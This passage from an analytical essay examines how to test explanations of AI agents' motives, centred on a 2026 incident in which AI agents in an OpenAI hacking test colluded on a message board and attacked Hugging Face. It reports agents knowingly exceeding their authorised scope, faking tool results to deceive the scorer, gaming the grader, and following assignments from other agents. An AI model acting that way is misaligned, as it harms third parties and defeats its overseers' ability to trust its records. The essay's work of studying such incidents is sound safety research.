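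| A hidden behaviour | That the model has one particular tendency | No, if wrong guesses cost nothing | For that tendency only | Success depends on how researchers trained the model |
| Prediction of similar cases | That the explanation fits the model's behaviour | Partly, since false explanations often mislead | Only for factors that vary between the cases | Agents can behave alike for different reasons |
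| Reruns with an edited context | Whether an item changes the rate of the action | For the items tested | For the items tested | The model may treat edited text unusually |
| Human annotation | What readers think the trace shows | Agreement with readers only | Agreement with readers only | Readers can share a wrong assumption |

The program is the best reference if researchers use it, but it is unclear whether they did for the synthetic firefighter log. Vineis and colleagues had no such program and relied on traces that a person had annotated.

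For language models, completeness is harder to establish than soundness. Suppose the manager changes the order of the tools, finds that this affects the bookings, and reads in the chain of thought that the agent chose rail because it came first. The explanation passes the test, but it may still omit an instruction to prefer rail, which the manager never thought to vary. A test with one known cause can show that an explanation omits that cause, but not that it includes all the others.

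A reader also can't establish that the stated reason is the real one by checking that the reasoning has no gaps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses the term "coverage" for whether a chain of thought contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output, and treats this as separate from faithfulness. For example, "The coast road is flooded, so rail is safer, so I will book rail" is easy to follow, and a reader would probably give it the top score for coverage even if the agent had booked rail because of the order of the tools.

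Planting many different causes gives better evidence. If a model's explanations named all 20 planted causes, a researcher could be 95% confident that they name at least 86% of causes of that kind, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. But at a rate of 86%, an explanation of an action with three such causes would name all three only 64% of the time, if omissions are independent.

The estimate also applies only to causes that resemble the planted ones. Most planted cues are short pieces of text that a researcher can add to a prompt and a judge can recognise in the reasoning. An association the model learned in training, such as a link between floods and long road closures, never appears in the context, so nobody can remove it by editing the prompt. Researchers can train such a cause into a model, as Plunkett and colleagues did, but they would be testing a different model from the one that booked the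 train.

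## Inferring motives from logs in the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planted a reason for the attack, so there was no ground truth to check an explanation against.

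Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used the agents' records to try to work out why they acted as they did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

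### How the investigators worked

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data, and they questioned nine of its researchers in some depth.

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took a random sample of 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three in the transcripts, and OpenAI later found six. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen because they mentioned the message board, including some the investigators already had. This set is a better basis for studying motives because it doesn't over-represent agents that were busy with the attack. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to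 the exact action that wrote them and probably identified the agent behind six more.

This check provides an estimate of how much of the record is missing, which most investigators have to guess. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records include a little over 90% of the activity on the board. But the check covers only what the agents did and wrote, and a habit from training could have influenced them without appearing in any transcript.

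Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the final set were millions of words or word fragments long. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators had it search the whole set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. It listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other instances of the model then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators read many messages and selected passages themselves, but the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they say they had to rely substantially on its judgement.

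The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had learned the real time. In a test against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. An error that large could invalidate an explanation that depends on which of two agents acted first.

### The evidence that agents wanted to understand the scorer

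Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents could work out the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. Many thought their task was impossible to solve that way.

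The agents' belief about the scorer was false. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it. An investigator who considered only how the scorer actually worked would find no sensible reason for the attack. As in Malle's account, the reason is what the agent believed, whether or not the belief was true.

The most direct evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several labels:

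| Reason found in the agent's writing | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Open-ended exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the top two labels, since 97 + 89 − 100 = 86. To separate the two motives, the model also chose a primary motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other attempts for about 30. If 15 of the 60 were mislabeled and belonged in the second group, the two motives would be about equally common. Wijk and colleagues say they did not have time to inspect the labels carefully and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The 100 agents are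 also not a random sample of the 700, and those that started the attack may have had different reasons from those that joined later.

The messages support the same conclusion. In the day or so before the attack, most activity on the board was about making a cheat look legitimate to the scorer. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, mostly on this subject. But agents wrote messages to influence one another, so a message is weaker evidence of an agent's motive than the agent's private reasoning.

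The agents' conduct is more informative about their motives. They kept working for days after they could produce the flag, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that they attacked Hugging Face to get the flag. Some also risked failing their own task to give the others information about the scorer, which an agent that wanted only to solve its own task would have had no reason to do.

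The agents could still have been looking for legitimate solutions. A solution that used the specified weakness would have passed the check they expected. Agents that were certain their task was impossible had no reason to look for one, but not every agent was certain. The agent that became a main coordinator of the attack wrote that it might find hidden logs of earlier attempts at its exact task. Such logs could have contained a solution, information about the scorer, or both. Wijk and colleagues add that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting.

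Agents interested only in the scorer should have lost interest once the attack produced nothing useful, so their behavior after that point could have been good evidence of their motives. Activity fell sharply on July 12, but many runs had ended at the same moment that day, for reasons the investigators don't know. The agent that had sent hundreds of assignments seemed to lose interest after finding no link between Hugging Face and the test, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

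### OpenAI's account of the motive

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, gives a different motive. It says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and that they attacked Hugging Face to find or steal them. Fortune (2026) had similarly said in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives both motives. It calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but adds that reasoning about the scorer often kept agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the flag.

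The accounts conflict less if we separate three questions:

- Why did the agents continue instead of submitting the flag? They believed the scorer would reject it.
- Why did they choose Hugging Face? They believed it might hold material from this test or related ones.
- What did they most want from that material? Wijk and colleagues say information about the scorer, while OpenAI's technical report says solutions.

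The evidence for the first two answers is good, and only the third is disputed. Even if the two organisations had agreed on the third, their agreement would not have been independent confirmation, because they studied many of the same records and OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own report.

OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Both findings suggest that persistence on very hard tasks contributed to the attack, but an agent stuck on such a task could want a solution, information about the scorer, or both.

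### Joining an attack they recognised as out of scope

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew their behaviour was unintended. Agents often said so in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." These agents, at least, did not misunderstand the task's limits when they attacked. But so few transcripts can't establish how many of the 700 agents recognised this.

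According to the investigators, the agents acted as they did because they expected the board's research to be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving as its reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". Either reason might have been enough. The statement might also be a rationalization, as the statements about survival in Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario mostly seemed to be.

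The evidence that agents wanted to help their peers is mixed. Only 21 of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour were labeled as having that motive. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group, which is stronger evidence than a friendly message. But several of them thought the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen the flag, so they had little to lose. Another agent cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

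Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined the attack. They may have copied one another, treated assignments as instructions, or reached the same conclusion separately. OpenAI trains models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes this training led them to improvise their own channels. A trained tendency to cooperate would be part of the causal history of the agents' reasons, which the investigators were not asked to study.

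A few agents held back. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another continued the attack but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it complied. Many of the agents that joined had similar objections, so having objections does not explain who refused. Comparing what the agents that refused and those that joined had read just before deciding might have revealed why they decided differently.

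### Altered and missing records

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool results that agents had faked. The agents were testing ways to deceive the scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they cannot rule out subtler ones, and their search missed some cases that they found in other ways.

Faked results undermine any check of an explanation against the trace. Suppose the furniture shop's agent had inserted into the trace a flood warning that no weather service sent. The explanation that the agent received a flood warning before booking the train would then match the trace but be false.

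The claim about motive is less vulnerable to this than an account of what the agents did, because the claim depends more on written reasoning. The investigators looked for agents that planned to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use different logs from the ones the investigators received.

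Some transcripts also had gaps where an agent's software environment had restarted. A restart returned the agent's memory to an earlier point, and one agent noted that it had found messages it did not remember writing. An investigator can't explain what an agent did during such a gap. But the gap may matter less for explaining the agent's later actions, because the agent had lost the same material, except for anything it had posted on the board.

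### A model that analysed its own kind

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and then did most of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine, and the model's summary did not make clear that this description was deceptive. A second instance of the model, asked to review the case, said the first may have overstated the problem. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

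It also made ordinary mistakes, such as omitting a large amount of data from an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. But sympathy with the agents may be the greater risk for a claim about motives, because a sympathetic reader tends to accept the reasons an agent gives for its actions. Reading more transcripts will not correct that bias. The investigators could have tested for it by having people and another company's model label the same 100 agents without seeing the original labels.

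### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give the official period as June 26 to July 13, although nearly all of their transcripts date from July 7 or later. Both periods exclude the training runs in which agents had used similar message boards since May, as well as the week after July 13, when agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems.

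OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version contained over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so some others appear only as paraphrases that readers cannot check. The investigators say they noted every other removal that was important to their conclusions. They note that OpenAI removed information about how the internal model was trained, which could have helped explain where its tendencies came from.

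The outside investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Even so, their counts and quotations deserve more weight than their choice of emphasis, on which OpenAI also gave feedback.

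### Soundness, completeness and the missing tests

Many agents probably attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the scorer worked. Their reasoning, messages and conduct all support this, and it explains why they continued after they could produce the flag. It is plausible but unproven that they cared more about the scorer than about finding solutions, because that claim depends on labels that nobody checked carefully. Saying that they wanted to learn about the scorer "rather than" find solutions goes too far, because 89 of the 100 agents expressed an interest in solutions or other attempts.

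The motive alone is an incomplete explanation because it leaves out the agents' beliefs that the scorer would check their methods, that their tasks were impossible, and that Hugging Face might have useful material. Wijk and colleagues describe these beliefs elsewhere in their report. But no single motive can explain what all 700 agents did. By the model's labels, about 40 of the 100 agents had a different primary motive.

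Reruns could have tested which motive mattered more, though not with the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, however, and the transcripts included at least 122 of its runs. Investigators could have restored its context from just before it joined the attack, replaced Hugging Face with a simulation, and varied what the agent was told it would find there:

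| Material available | Agent wants to understand the scorer | Agent wants solutions | Either motive is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer information and solutions | Joins | Joins | Joins |
| Scorer information only | Joins | Declines | Joins |
| Solutions only | Declines | Joins | Joins |
| Neither | Declines | Declines | Declines |

If agents still joined when neither was available, they probably had another motive, such as helping their peers. About 17 runs of each version would usually detect a fall in joining from 90% to 50%. The result might not apply to the internal model, though. The experiment would also hold the board's contents fixed, so it would test one agent's decision, not how 1,200 agents influenced one another.

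In a different rerun, researchers could truthfully tell agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If the agents then stopped attacking, their false belief about the scorer must have enabled the original attack. But this test could not show whether they had wanted solutions or information about the scorer more, because they would no longer need either.

In a related test after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they used the software and standing instructions of its commercial products. This result is useful for preventing another attack, but it doesn't identify the original motive, because the product setup changes many things at once and includes instructions to stay within bounds.

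Some of the missing evidence may already be in the transcripts. Investigators could count what agents searched for after gaining access to Hugging Face. An agent that searched for its own task probably wanted a solution or an earlier attempt, while one that searched for grading code wanted information about the scorer. These counts would not depend on the agents' explanations. Records from after July 13 could also help. Agents that had lost access to Hugging Face had to look elsewhere, and their next searches might show what they were still trying to find.
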